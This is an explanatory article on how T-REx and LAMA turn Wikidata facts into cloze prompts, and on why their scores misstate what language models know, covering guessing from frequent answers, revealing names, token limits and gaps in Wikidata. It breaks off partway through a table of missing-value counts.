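# Limits of Wikipedia-derived fact benchmarks such as T-REx for measuring what language models know

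## How a fact from Wikidata becomes a test question

Factual-knowledge benchmarks test how much a language model has retained from its training text. A language model learns to predict missing or following words in very large amounts of text, and in the process it picks up facts, such as where Dante was born. To find out which facts it has picked up, researchers turn known facts into unfinished sentences, let the model complete them, and count how often the completion matches the recorded answer. Writing tens of thousands of facts by hand would take a long time, so many researchers take them from Wikipedia and its sister projects. The best-known source is T-REx, a dataset that Hady Elsahar and colleagues published in 2018. Research papers still report T-REx scores in 2026.

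### Wikipedia, Wikidata and DBpedia

Volunteers write Wikipedia's articles in ordinary prose. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, launched Wikidata as a separate project in October 2012. In their paper *Wikidata*, Vrandečić and Krötzsch (2014) introduced it as a "Wikipedia for data", a place to manage the encyclopedia's factual information across languages. According to Library Carpentry's *What is Wikidata?*, both people and automated programs (bots) edit it. By early 2025 it held about 1.65 billion statements.

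Dublin Core's *Wikidata* describes the fixed structure of these statements. Every thing has a Q-number, every property has a P-number, and a statement links a thing to a value through a property. Editors may add qualifiers, such as the dates between which the statement held, and references to a source. Without the qualifiers and references, a statement is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). A store of facts in this form is called a knowledge base.

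DBpedia, by contrast, gets its facts from Wikipedia. Universities in Leipzig and Mannheim develop its software, which extracts structured data from Wikipedia's articles, and the first release came in January 2007. Contributors type or upload Wikidata's facts, and some of Wikipedia's own fact boxes take their contents from Wikidata.

The facts in T-REx are Wikidata triples aligned with Wikipedia abstracts, the opening passages of articles. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), who built the best-known test on T-REx in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, describe their selection as a subset of Wikidata triples, and *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) describes the alignment. Other papers often use a shorthand that gets the origin wrong and makes T-REx sound like DBpedia, whose facts are extracted from Wikipedia. Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues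 (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval*, the paper on Amazon's software library for testing language models, call the triples “extracted from Wikipedia”, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) refers to “knowledge-base triples from Wikipedia”.

A program matched the triples to the text, although *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) calls the alignment “human-curated”. Petroni and colleagues describe it as automatic and warn that it can be noisy, but they also note that Elsahar's team measured 97.8 percent accuracy on a test set. That figure measures whether triple and text belong together, not whether the triple is true. A mistake in a T-REx fact is therefore a mistake in Wikidata or in the matching, and correcting a Wikipedia article afterwards does not remove it.

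### One fact from triple to mark

Petroni and colleagues built the LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) probe. One example in their paper starts with the Wikidata triple (Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, P19, Florence), where P19 is the property for place of birth.

For each relation, the researchers wrote one template by hand, with a slot for the subject and a slot for the object, such as “[S] was born in [O]”. Filling in the subject's name and leaving the object blank produces a cloze prompt, “Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ...”. The model tested here, BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model from 2018, ranks about 21,000 candidate words by how probable each is in the gap, rather than writing a free answer. Its top five are Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. Rome and Florence have the same log probability to one decimal place, −1.8, or roughly a 17 percent chance each.

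The reference answer, meaning the answer stored in the benchmark, is Florence, but the model ranks Rome first. It therefore gets a mark of 0, the same as for an unrelated word such as “Tuesday”. This measure, which Petroni and colleagues call precision at one (P@1), gives a 1 if the reference answer comes first and a 0 otherwise. They also report looser versions such as P@10, which would give a 1 here because Florence is among the model's top ten words. They then average the marks.

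Newer models write whole continuations, so the last steps differ slightly. In fmeval, the triple (Berlin, capital of, Germany) becomes the prompt “Berlin is the capital of”. The library then checks whether the reference answer, “Germany”, appears anywhere in the model's continuation. If the model continues with “Germany, and is also its most populous city”, it scores 1.

Turning a triple into a sentence loses information. *UniArk* (2024) shows LAMA's template for the capital relation, “[X] is the capital of [Y]”, alongside Wikidata's description of the relation, which covers states, departments and cantons as well as countries. A reader who sees only the template will expect a country. Schwöbel and colleagues cite Bloemfontein, which Wikidata lists as a capital of both South Africa and Free State Province; fmeval accepts either answer. The conversion also drops dates. The reference answer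 to the LAMA prompt “Dani Alves plays with” is Barcelona, but footballers change clubs and the prompt doesn't specify a season.

The template's wording also matters. Petroni and colleagues found that a different template would have improved results for some relations and worsened them for others. They concluded that the probe measures a lower bound on what a model knows, and compared it to a conventional knowledge base, which returns nothing if the user types “is-working-for” when the relation is named “works-For”. Later researchers responded by collecting many wordings for each relation. The 2021 consistency study gathered an average of 8.63 patterns for each of 38 relations, and *UniArk* used GPT-3.5 to help produce 1,526 paraphrases for 40 relations.

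The lower-bound argument is sound as far as wording goes, but it does not account for lucky guesses. A model that never saw Conti in training, but has learned that people with Italian names tend to come from a handful of Italian cities, will sometimes guess the right city, which raises its score.

### What the average means

Write $y_i$ for the model's output on prompt $i$, $A_i$ for the set of reference answers to it, and $m(y_i, A_i)$ for the mark, which is 1 or 0. With $N$ facts in the benchmark, the recall score is

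$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(y_i, A_i).$$

P@1 and fmeval's score are both of this form. They differ in $m$.

Petroni and colleagues average LAMA scores within each relation and then across relations. On the T-REx part of LAMA, which has 34,039 facts in 41 relations, BERT-large scores 32.3 percent. Two of those relations, "capital of" and a similar one, pair one subject with one object. They contain under 3 percent of the facts but get nearly 5 percent of the weight, and BERT-large scores 74.5 percent on them. Weighting the published group averages by number of facts instead gives about 31.5 percent. The difference is small here but would grow if the relations were more uneven in size.

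“Recall” in this sense differs from other measures with the same name. In information retrieval, the study of search systems, recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search returns. fmeval itself contains two other kinds. For text classification, recall is true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives. For question answering, “recall over words” is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the output. The benchmark's recall score could also be written as hits divided by hits plus misses, but its denominator contains only the items someone put on the list, while the denominator in search is supposed to contain everything relevant.

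Even with perfect marking, a score of 60 percent means that a model knows 60 percent of the facts in the benchmark, though it is easy to read as 60 percent of all facts. Let $K$ be the facts the model knows, $B$ the facts in the benchmark and $W$ all the facts in the world. The test measures $|K \cap B|/|B|$, which would estimate $|K \cap W|/|W|$ only if $B$ were a random sample of $W$. Nobody has a list of $W$ to sample from, and the makers of these tests do not try. Schwöbel and colleagues picked relations by hand, which is sensible for a test but does not produce a random sample. They started from more than 600 T-REx relations, dropped those too broad for a precise question, as in (Laozi, is a, Chinese classic text), and kept about 32,000 prompts in 15 categories, including capitals, founders, film directors, river tributaries and company subsidiaries.

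The same model can score very differently on different lists of facts. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a conventional 360-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tested it on several benchmarks. It scored 46.3 percent on T-REx, 16.2 on PopQA (questions about lesser-known entities), 7.5 on TriviaQA and 0.3 on SimpleQA Verified, whose questions are deliberately difficult. Depending on the benchmark, one could estimate that the model knows anywhere from 0.3 to 46 percent of the world's facts. Some of the spread surely comes from the format of the questions and the marking, so a score depends on both the list of facts and the method of testing.

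Petroni and colleagues define knowing a fact as being able to predict the missing object in a cloze sentence that expresses it. This definition is workable for an experiment, but they caution that BERT may succeed for the wrong reasons, having learned which names tend to occur together without understanding the sentence.

### Who runs these tests

Researchers at Facebook AI Research and University College London built LAMA to learn whether a language model could stand in for a knowledge base. They compared BERT-large with a program that extracts triples from text. The program received sentences known to express the test facts, plus generous help in identifying names, and scored 33.8 percent on T-REx. BERT-large scored 32.3 percent, a striking result for 2019. More recent models do far better. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and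 colleagues, 2025) reports a P@1 of 60.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. That score is not strictly comparable with BERT-large's, because it comes from a set of 11,615 prompts and counts an answer as correct if its first token (a word or piece of a word) matches.

Amazon's fmeval library helps engineers choose or adapt a model before they deploy it. It runs inside Amazon's cloud services, where a user can start an evaluation with a few clicks. Factual knowledge is one of its five built-in evaluations, alongside accuracy, robustness, toxicity and stereotyping. The factual knowledge score can therefore influence which model a company puts in front of its customers.

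Researchers now report T-REx alongside other benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues build models that look facts up in an external database instead of memorising them, and they use T-REx to show that the lookups help. Their 382-million-parameter model scores 58.1 percent on the measure they call exact match, against 52.0 for an ordinary model of the same size and 60.5 for the much larger Llama 2 7B. Under P@1, the gain over the ordinary model shrinks from 6.1 points to 0.1, and Llama 2 7B is almost ten points ahead. In the follow-up by Feldman and colleagues, from July 2026, a 360-million-parameter model gains 20.9 points over the ordinary one on SimpleQA Verified but only 1.1 on T-REx, so someone who saw only the T-REx result would think the method had barely worked.

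Other papers use the dataset for narrower purposes. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) examines whether models fall back on vague answers when they lack the precise one, and uses only eight T-REx relations in which each subject should have a single object. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* looks for facts in a model's internal states and keeps only those the model already gets right or nearly right, so every model has its own test set. *The Future of Facts* uses about 1,000 T-REx sentences as further training text and does not test on the dataset. Two results labeled “T-REx” may therefore come from different test questions, even though the facts have the same source.

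Fact prompts are also the main tool for testing knowledge editing, in which researchers change single facts inside a trained model without retraining it. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists the usual criteria: the edited model should give the new answer, still give it when the prompt is reworded, and keep its answers about unrelated facts unchanged. Researchers check each criterion by comparing the model's output with a stored answer.

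*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) uses CounterFact, a different collection of triples. Before any editing, Llama 3 8B recalled 52.8 percent of the held-out facts when another language model judged the answers, and 29.1 percent when the continuation had to begin with the stored answer. Adding a learned prefix to each prompt raised the first figure to as much as 77.3 percent. This fits well with the old argument that a benchmark score is a lower bound on what a model knows, although the prefix may partly teach the model what kind of answer the test requires.

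### The limits that fmeval's makers state

Schwöbel and colleagues warn that the knowledge underlying their factual-knowledge test “might be incomplete, out of date or inaccurate”. The test also shares the weaknesses of question-answering evaluation because it compares outputs with reference answers. In their example, the reference answer to a question about who lives in the imperial palace in Tokyo is “the Imperial Family”, so a word-for-word comparison rejects “the Emperor of Japan”. They add that most questions in their question-answering datasets have unambiguous answers, such as a country, a city or a person's name.

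The warning includes no figures, and the problems it describes can either raise or lower scores. A model loses marks for true answers if the list of accepted answers is incomplete, but earns a mark for repeating an error if a stored fact is false. An outdated fact can raise or lower the score, depending on whether the model's training text is older or newer than the snapshot, the dated copy from which the benchmark was made. It is therefore not obvious in advance whether a given score is too high or too low, or by how much.

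## How T-REx and LAMA select their facts, and what guessing earns

A Wikidata triple must pass two filters to become a LAMA question. *T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018) kept the triples that a program could match to text in a Wikipedia abstract. Petroni and colleagues then took 41 relations and kept only the triples whose object is a single word in the vocabulary of every model they tested. Many of the resulting questions are guessable, although nobody intended this. Some answers recur hundreds of times within a relation, and many subjects have names that contain or suggest the answer.

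### How the pipeline matches triples to text

T-REx began as training material for programs that extract facts from text or write text from facts. Such programs need many examples of sentences paired with the triples they express. The text came from DBpedia Abstracts, a corpus of 4.6 million English abstracts, and the triples came from Wikidata's "truthy" dump of 3 May 2017, which held 144 million. A truthy dump keeps only the best-ranked statements for each property and leaves out qualifiers and references. DBpedia's role as the source of the text may explain some of the confusion about where the facts come from.

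The pipeline processes one abstract at a time:

1. It splits the abstract into sentences and words and records their positions.
2. DBpedia Spotlight, an entity linker, finds names in the text and connects each one to the thing it stands for, so that "Brixton" points to the London district.
3. A date tagger converts expressions of time into a standard format.
4. A predicate linker marks any words that match a relation's label or one of its aliases, such as "born in" for place of birth.
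5. A coreference step works out what the pronouns refer to. It uses Wikidata's entries on gender and type to list the pronouns that could stand for the article's main entity, and links those pronouns to it.
6. An aligner pairs sentences with triples.

Elsahar and colleagues wrote three aligners, all based on distant supervision, the assumption that a sentence mentioning both the subject and object of a known triple also expresses that triple. Their example is a two-sentence text about David Bowie. The first sentence describes him as an English singer who later worked as an actor. The second gives his birthplace as Brixton, London, and names his mother, Margaret Mary, and his father, Haywood Stenton.

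NoSub treats every sentence in an abstract as being about the article's main entity, so it only has to find the other end of the triple. It aligns Bowie's birthplace with the second sentence even though that sentence refers to him as "He". It misses the triple that places Brixton in London because Bowie is at neither end.

AllEnt checks every pair of entities in a sentence, including those referred to by pronouns, and keeps each pair that Wikidata connects. It finds the Brixton triple, but it also matches the second sentence to a triple about the parents' divorce and another about Margaret Mary's death in London, only because the names occur together.

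SPO (subject, predicate, object) also requires words for the relation. It keeps Bowie's occupation as an actor because the text includes "worked as", but drops his nationality, which appears only in the adjective "English".

| Aligner | Alignments | Abstracts covered | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoSub | 5.2 million | 2.85 million | 642 |
| AllEnt | 11.1 million | 3.09 million | 633 |
| SPO | 1.2 million | 0.79 million | 336 |

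T-REx is usually described as a dataset of 11 million triples. AllEnt produced those triples, but the 97.8 percent accuracy that people quote alongside that number is for NoSub's output.

### Facts that never get aligned

Even AllEnt found no alignments in about a third of the abstracts. Its 11.1 million alignments cover at most 7.7 percent of the triples in the dump, and fewer if several sentences express the same triple. Most of the missing triples are absent because Wikidata describes many things that have no English Wikipedia article, and because an abstract leaves out most of what Wikidata records about its subject. The program can also miss a fact that the abstract states.

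Nobody seems to have measured how often that happened in T-REx. The closest evidence comes from *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger project of the same kind. It matched 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to 316 language editions of Wikipedia, using copies from 1 November 2025. Shen, Lai and colleagues audited 500 cases in which their program had a usable article but found no match for the statement. Annotators searched the whole page and found the fact in 24 percent of these cases (95 percent confidence interval, 20 to 28 percent). The rate was 17 percent for editions with at least 100,000 articles, including English, and 36 percent for the smallest editions.

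The annotators also recorded why the program had missed each fact. In 46 percent of the misses, the article phrased the fact in a way that the matching rules didn't cover. In 29 percent, the fact was in a section that the program did not search by default. Another 19 percent came from missing aliases for the entity, and the remaining 6 percent came from faults in rendering the page or splitting it into words.

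These causes affect T-REx to different degrees. NoSub and AllEnt work regardless of how a sentence words the relation, so a paraphrase causes them to miss a fact only if it doesn't name the entity, as when an article calls someone "a Parisian" and never mentions Paris. Missing aliases would hurt T-REx in much the same way. A fact's position in the article should matter much more, because T-REx covers only the abstract. In FactNet, infobox fields and table cells supplied 42.5 percent of all matches, and T-REx used neither. Shen and colleagues also found that dates and relationships between people, such as birth dates and spouses, went unmatched more often than quantities did (32 versus 19 percent).

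The facts that remain in T-REx are the sort that an encyclopedia's editors put in an opening passage. Such facts probably appear in other texts too, which makes them easier for a model to recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, a model with publicly available training text, through its training and found that a fact's frequency in that text strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts and found that even the leading ones recalled popular facts better than little-known ones, with a gap that often exceeded 25 percent. A model should therefore score higher on T-REx than on randomly drawn Wikidata triples.

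A fact in an article's abstract is prominent within that article, but the article itself can be about something hardly anyone has heard of. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), who introduced *BEAR*, a later benchmark of factual knowledge, give the examples of Umber Island and Brooklyn Island, two islands near Antarctica that appear in LAMA. Few texts outside an encyclopedia would mention them, so Wiland and colleagues believe that LAMA favors models trained on Wikipedia, such as BERT.

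### What LAMA keeps

Petroni and colleagues used 41 of the more than 600 relations in T-REx, with one handwritten template and at most 1,000 facts for each. Several relations had fewer, so the total is 34,039 facts. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) objects that lists of this kind can only reveal knowledge that the experimenters thought to ask about.

The restriction with the largest consequences is that the object must be a single token. Petroni and colleagues had two reasons for it. First, producing an answer of several tokens requires additional settings, such as how many partial answers to keep and how to correct for length, and these would affect the score independently of what the model knows. Second, they wanted to compare models fairly. Ranking the right word first is harder with a larger vocabulary, and ELMo's had about 800,000 tokens while BERT's had about 30,000. They therefore let every model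 choose from the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies shared.

Requiring each answer to be a single token worked for the models of 2019 but fits others badly, because each family of models splits words differently. Wiland and colleagues give the example of Togo, which the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters splits into "To" and "go", while the version that ignores capitals keeps "togo" as one token. They checked 194 country names and found that a single-token rule would exclude 32 percent for the first version, 27 percent for the second and 88 percent for RoBERTa, a successor of BERT that splits words differently.

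They also counted how many of LAMA's own facts would have to go if someone wanted to test two other models:

| Relation | XLM-RoBERTa (base) | RoBERTa (base) |
|---|---|---|
| On continent | 74.5% | 80.2% |
| Has capital | 45.8% | 89.8% |
| Official language | 30.9% | 45.1% |
| Musical instrument | 58.7% | 100% |
| Mean over relations | 31.7% | 62.9% |

For RoBERTa, none of the questions about musical instruments remain. Researchers who want to compare several models usually keep only the questions whose answers are tokens shared by all of them, so the test shrinks and its content changes as they add models. Antarctica is the reference answer to 72 percent of the continent questions, and losing that word would explain most of the 74 and 80 percent in the first row. Two papers can therefore report "LAMA" scores based on quite different questions about continents.

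### A few answers to many questions

Antarctica is an extreme case, but answers repeat often in other relations too. LAMA's T-REx part has an average of 830 facts per relation but only 151 distinct answers, according to *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019). More than half of the answers about people's native language are "French". "Jazz" accounts for over 70 percent of the answers about genre, according to *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024).

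Wiland and colleagues attribute the number of Antarctic islands to random sampling, since Wikidata has entries for many small places. The single-token rule must have worsened the skew, because North America and South America are two words each and so can't be reference answers.

Petroni and colleagues knew that answers repeat and included a baseline to show how much this could raise a score. For every question in a relation, the baseline ignores the subject and gives the most frequent object in that relation's test data. It scores 22.0 percent, compared with 32.3 percent for BERT-large. Four of the six language models they compared scored lower than the baseline, and the best of these four, Transformer-XL, scored 18.3 percent.

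BERT-large far outscores the baseline on one-to-one relations but barely beats it on N-M relations, where a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects. The baseline gives a fixed answer regardless of the subject. In the two one-to-one relations, such as "capital of", it scores 1.8 percent and BERT-large 74.5. Where many subjects share an object, as with native languages, the scores are 23.9 and 34.2 percent. In N-M relations, such as "shares a border with", they are 22.0 and 24.3 percent.

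Subtracting the baseline's 22.0 from BERT's 32.3 does not isolate what BERT knows. The baseline is built from the benchmark's own answers, which BERT was not given. Its score is the most a model could get by always giving the same answer within each relation, and a model would reach it only if that answer was also the benchmark's most common one. A correct "French" is also not necessarily a guess, since BERT may well have learned that a particular actor spoke French.

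Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two by changing the average. Let $O_r$ be the set of distinct answers in relation $r$, and $a_o$ the share of questions with answer $o$ that the model gets right. Their stricter score for the relation is

$$M_r = \frac{1}{|O_r|}\sum_{o \in O_r} a_o,$$

so that all the questions about Antarctica together count as much as all the questions about Asia. A model that always gives the same answer gets $a_o = 1$ for one object and 0 for all others, which makes its score $1/|O_r|$. Averaged over the relations, the most-frequent-object baseline drops from 22.0 to 2.2 percent. BERT-large drops from 32.3 to 25.7.

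That is a loss of about a fifth, compared with nine tenths for the baseline, so BERT-large was not just repeating the most common answer. But both its errors and its successes lean towards common words. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large did better when its training text mentioned the object often, and found no such correlation for the subject.

### Names that give the answer away

Reweighting the answers does not fix questions that contain or suggest their own answer. LAMA includes questions about where the London Jazz Festival takes place and who produces the iPod Touch. The second requires only a loose association between "iPod" and "Apple". If the subject is "Apple Watch", the prompt already contains the company's name.

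Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, tested subtler cases using French-speaking actors. Asked for their native languages, BERT-base gives French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis. Only the first is right. The pattern strongly suggests that BERT-base based all five answers on how the names sound, in which case it gets credit for a guess about Jean Marais. This strategy raises scores on LAMA as a whole, because people with Italian-sounding names often do speak Italian.

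To find out how much it pays, Poerner and colleagues removed such questions and called the remainder LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". They did so in two steps:

- **String match.** They deleted every triple in which the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This removed 12 percent of all triples, but 81 percent of those about manufacturers and 75 percent of those about what something is named after.
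- **Person names.** For birthplace, place of death, nationality, native language and language used, they asked BERT which language, city or country each part of the person's name is common in. If the correct answer was among BERT's top three for either part, they deleted the triple. This removed 58 percent of the native-language questions and 56 percent of those about nationality.

On LAMA's T-REx questions together with a smaller set from another source, BERT-large's score fell from 30.6 to 24.6 percent after the first step and to 23.0 after the second. BERT-base's score fell from 29.2 to 20.2.

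A comparison by Poerner and colleagues suggests that the deleted questions were not simply the easy ones, about famous products and people. In one version of their own model, they replaced the subject's name with a vector for the entity, which another program had learned from Wikipedia's text and links. This version, which cannot read the name, scored 29.1 percent on the full set and 28.2 percent on LAMA-UHN, so the remaining questions were hardly more difficult for a model that had never used the names.

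LAMA-UHN can err in the other direction by deleting questions about facts BERT has learned. If BERT associates "Jean" with French, the filter deletes the question about Jean Marais's language, even if BERT has also learned that he spoke French. A revealing name also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When asked what Hamburg Airport is named after, BERT-large ranked "Hess", "Hermann" and "Schmidt" above "Hamburg". The drop of seven to nine points is best read as how much these questions raised BERT's score, and part of that increase would have reflected facts it had learned.

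### WIKI-UNI: the same relations with evenly spread answers

Two years later Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built WIKI-UNI, a test of about 70,000 facts in which no answer is more common than another within the same relation. For each of LAMA's 41 relations, they drew up to 50,000 triples with single-token objects from Wikidata and removed those whose object was missing from the model's vocabulary. They then counted how often each object occurred in the relation and took the median of these counts. They removed objects that occurred less often than the median and kept only the median number of triples for each of the others. For example, if five cities occurred 1,000, 40, 12, 3 and 1 times, the median would be 12, and the test would contain 12 questions for each of the first three cities and none for the other two.

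On average, the five most common answers of a relation cover 48 percent of its questions in LAMA and 7.8 percent in WIKI-UNI. BERT-large's predictions were only slightly more varied in WIKI-UNI, where its five most common predictions covered 52.2 percent of the questions, compared with 57.9 percent in LAMA. If the model responded to each subject individually, its predictions should have become much more varied. Its P@1 fell from 30.36 percent in LAMA to 16.47 percent in WIKI-UNI. RoBERTa-large showed the same pattern, and its P@1 fell from 23.65 to 13.59 percent.

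Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well as the answer, giving BERT-large prompts such as "[MASK] was born in [MASK]". In more than half of the relations, the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers correlated above 0.6 with how often it gave each answer when it could see the subjects. They concluded that BERT mostly guesses from the wording of the prompt, with a moderate influence from the subject, and that models of this type are not reliable sources of facts.

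The experiment clearly shows that BERT favors certain answers. The drop of almost 14 points is harder to interpret, because WIKI-UNI differs from LAMA in more than its distribution of answers. Its triples come straight from Wikidata, without the requirement that a Wikipedia abstract mention them, so its subjects may well be more obscure. When Jiang and colleagues kept LAMA's subjects and weighted the answers equally, BERT-large lost only 6.6 points. Some of the additional loss on WIKI-UNI probably comes from its harder subjects.

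BERT-large still scores 16.47 percent on WIKI-UNI. The most common answer for a relation covers 1.7 percent of its questions on average, so giving the same answer every time could score no more than that. BERT-large scores about ten times as much, so it must be using the subject somehow. Part of this could again be the subject's name, since WIKI-UNI doesn't filter out names that reveal the answer.

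### Prompts that fit the answer sheet

These findings bear on the argument that LAMA scores are a lower bound, because better wording might bring out more knowledge. Jiang and colleagues had looked for better wordings by collecting Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of known triples. They turned the words between the two into prompts and tested these on separate training facts. The best single prompt for each relation raised BERT-large's score from 32.3 to 39.4 percent, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 43.9 percent.

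Some of the highest-scoring prompts are odd. For the relation between a person and the place where they worked, the handwritten template "x used to work in y" scores 11.0 percent, while "x was born in y" scores 40.3. For citizenship, "x is y citizen" scores zero and "x returned to y" scores 43.6. Cao and colleagues, who list these examples, also measured how far the answers BERT favors when the subject is hidden differ from the answers in LAMA. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The kinds of prompt with lower divergence had higher P@1 scores. Handwritten prompts had a divergence of 12.27 and a P@1 of 30.36, mined prompts had 10.40 and 39.49, and prompts assembled by a search algorithm had 10.27 and 40.36.

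The correlation covers only three kinds of prompts, and it doesn't rule out that the new wordings also help BERT recall facts. Under the stricter average, which counts every distinct answer equally, the gain from the best single prompt shrinks from 7.1 points to 2.4, and the gain from the combination shrinks from 11.6 to 5.0. So more than half of each improvement depended on common answers.

Worked examples placed before the question have a similar effect. Cao and colleagues put ten other facts of the same relation before each prompt, none with the correct answer as its object, and BERT-large's score rose from 30.36 to 36.23 percent. Among candidates of the right type, such as cities, the correct answer moved up in rank in 33 percent of cases, moved down in 31 percent and kept the same rank in the rest. The examples helped BERT give the right type of answer but hardly helped it pick the correct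 one.

### How much larger models gain

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of favorite answers more directly. For each relation, they replaced the subject with a mask, noted which answer the model then gave the highest probability, and used that answer for every question. With LAMA's handwritten templates, BERT-base's favorite answers score 5.2 percent on LAMA and 1.1 percent on WIKI-UNI. With OptiPrompt, which tunes the prompt's internal representation on training facts, they score 16.5 percent on LAMA.

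For blind guessing with ordinary prompts, 5.2 percent is a more realistic figure than the frequency baseline's 22.0 percent, because the answer BERT prefers is often not the most common one in LAMA. Given the template about religious affiliation with no subject filled in, BERT-base assigns "Christian" a probability of about 90 percent. Such a preference also lowers the score, because it can override something the model knows. For the Albanians, BERT-base answers "Christian", while LAMA's answer is "Muslim".

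To remove the preference, Xu and colleagues ran each prompt twice, once with the subject and once with the mask in its place, and subtracted one internal representation from the other:

$$\tilde{V} = V_{T(x)} - V_{T(\cdot)}.$$

Here $V_{T(x)}$ is the model's final-layer vector at the blank when prompt $T$ contains the subject $x$, and $V_{T(\cdot)}$ is the same vector without a subject. The model then chooses its answer from the difference $\tilde{V}$. With this correction, BERT-base gives "Muslim" for the Albanians. The method was applied to three BERT-type models and to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters that writes text from left to right. The table gives accuracy with the handwritten templates before and after the correction. The scores are higher than in the earlier experiments because the models chose only among answers of the right type.

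| Model | LAMA | LAMA-UHN | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 37.1 → 32.4 | 27.2 → 22.5 | 20.0 → 24.2 |
| BERT-large | 38.7 → 32.2 | 30.0 → 23.0 | 22.6 → 26.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 36.4 → 30.7 | 28.3 → 22.0 | 20.1 → 24.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.9 → 48.4 | 46.7 → 43.5 | 27.5 → 31.9 |

The correction lowers every score on the two tests with uneven answers and raises every score on WIKI-UNI. This would be expected if it removes lucky guesses on the first two tests and unlucky ones on WIKI-UNI. It also removes much of the apparent advantage of tuned prompts. For BERT-large on LAMA, OptiPrompt's lead over the handwritten templates falls from 13.7 points to 6.4.

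Llama 2 depends less on its favored answers than BERT-large does. Correcting for them lowers its LAMA score by 3.5 points, compared with 6.5 for BERT-large, although Llama 2's score is much higher before the correction. Removing revealing names lowers Llama 2's score by a tenth and BERT-large's by more than a fifth. This second comparison somewhat favors Llama 2, because the filter for person names relied on BERT's associations and may leave in names that are revealing to Llama 2.

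WIKI-UNI remains difficult for Llama 2 even after the correction. The gap between its LAMA and WIKI-UNI scores shrinks from 24.4 points to 16.5, while BERT-large's gap shrinks from 16.1 to 6.1. If favorite answers were the main reason for Llama 2's lower score on WIKI-UNI, the correction should have closed more of the gap. This fits the suspicion that WIKI-UNI covers more obscure subjects, and it is a reason not to attribute the whole difference between the two tests to guessing. Xu and colleagues are more hopeful than Cao and colleagues were. They think language models could serve as knowledge bases, provided that testers correct for the prompt.

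There seem to be no comparable measurements for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. These models know far more than Llama 2 7B, so they need to guess less on facts as prominent as those in T-REx, but they can presumably guess better than BERT could on the facts they don't know. Some researchers now control for guessing in the test itself. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests whether a model that fails to recall an answer can complete it from its first token. Because a first token can make an answer easy to guess, the experiment also uses the beginnings of wrong answers that are of the same type and were equally probable beforehand. The ordinary T-REx score, including the one that fmeval computes, has no such control.

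## Missing facts

A model can get credit for guessing facts it never learned, but it can also be denied credit for a true answer because nobody has entered that answer in Wikidata. Gaps in Wikidata also limit which questions a benchmark can include. If a scientist has no entry, a benchmark built from Wikidata has no questions about her, so its scores don't reflect whether a model knows her work.

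### Why Wikidata is incomplete

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to measure gaps in knowledge bases, lists several causes of these gaps. Editors and bots work from incomplete sources, and some material exists only in print or on web pages that nothing links to. Programs that extract facts from text miss many of them. Human editors also run out of time, especially for obscure subjects. The survey gives no example of an incomplete entry because readers had completed each one printed in the same researchers' earlier papers.

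Wikidata's volunteers choose what to work on, and few edit across the whole of it. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers on the resulting gaps. Women make up less than 22 percent of the people with entries. Western artists typically have four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks have nine times as many as non-Western ones. Wikidata also requires the people it covers to be notable, which tends to exclude those with everyday occupations. One study in the review found that the gender gap mostly reflects society and the available sources, whereas the gap between Western and non-Western artists seems to come at least partly from Wikidata itself.

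More recently, Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026), in *SQuIREL*, found 12,645 British writers in Wikidata and 1,822 Nigerian ones. They scored each entry on six features, including references, qualifiers, links from other entries and the number of languages, and sorted the entries into clusters. The poorest cluster contained 80 percent of the Nigerian men, 66 percent of the Nigerian women and about a third of the British writers of either sex. In a second comparison, 48 percent of Brazilian oil paintings fell into the poorest cluster and none of the French ones did, although the Brazilian entries had higher median scores on some features, such as languages. These scores measure how detailed an entry is and don't count missing values, but an entry that editors have barely touched probably lacks some.

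### How many values are missing

The newest counts by relation seem to date from 2023. In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) chose suitable types of subject for each relation, such as software for "developed by", and counted the subjects that had no value. Their main results cover 16 of LAMA's 41 relations, ten of which appear below. The last column is the number of subjects with no value divided by the sum of the other two columns. Some subjects have several statements, so the true share of subjects with no value is, if anything, higher.

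| Relation | Statements in Wikidata | Subjects with no value | Share empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 264,778 | 7,871,085 | 97% |
| Continent | 71,101 | 889,134 | 93% |
| Place founded | 43,254 | 225,578 | 84% |
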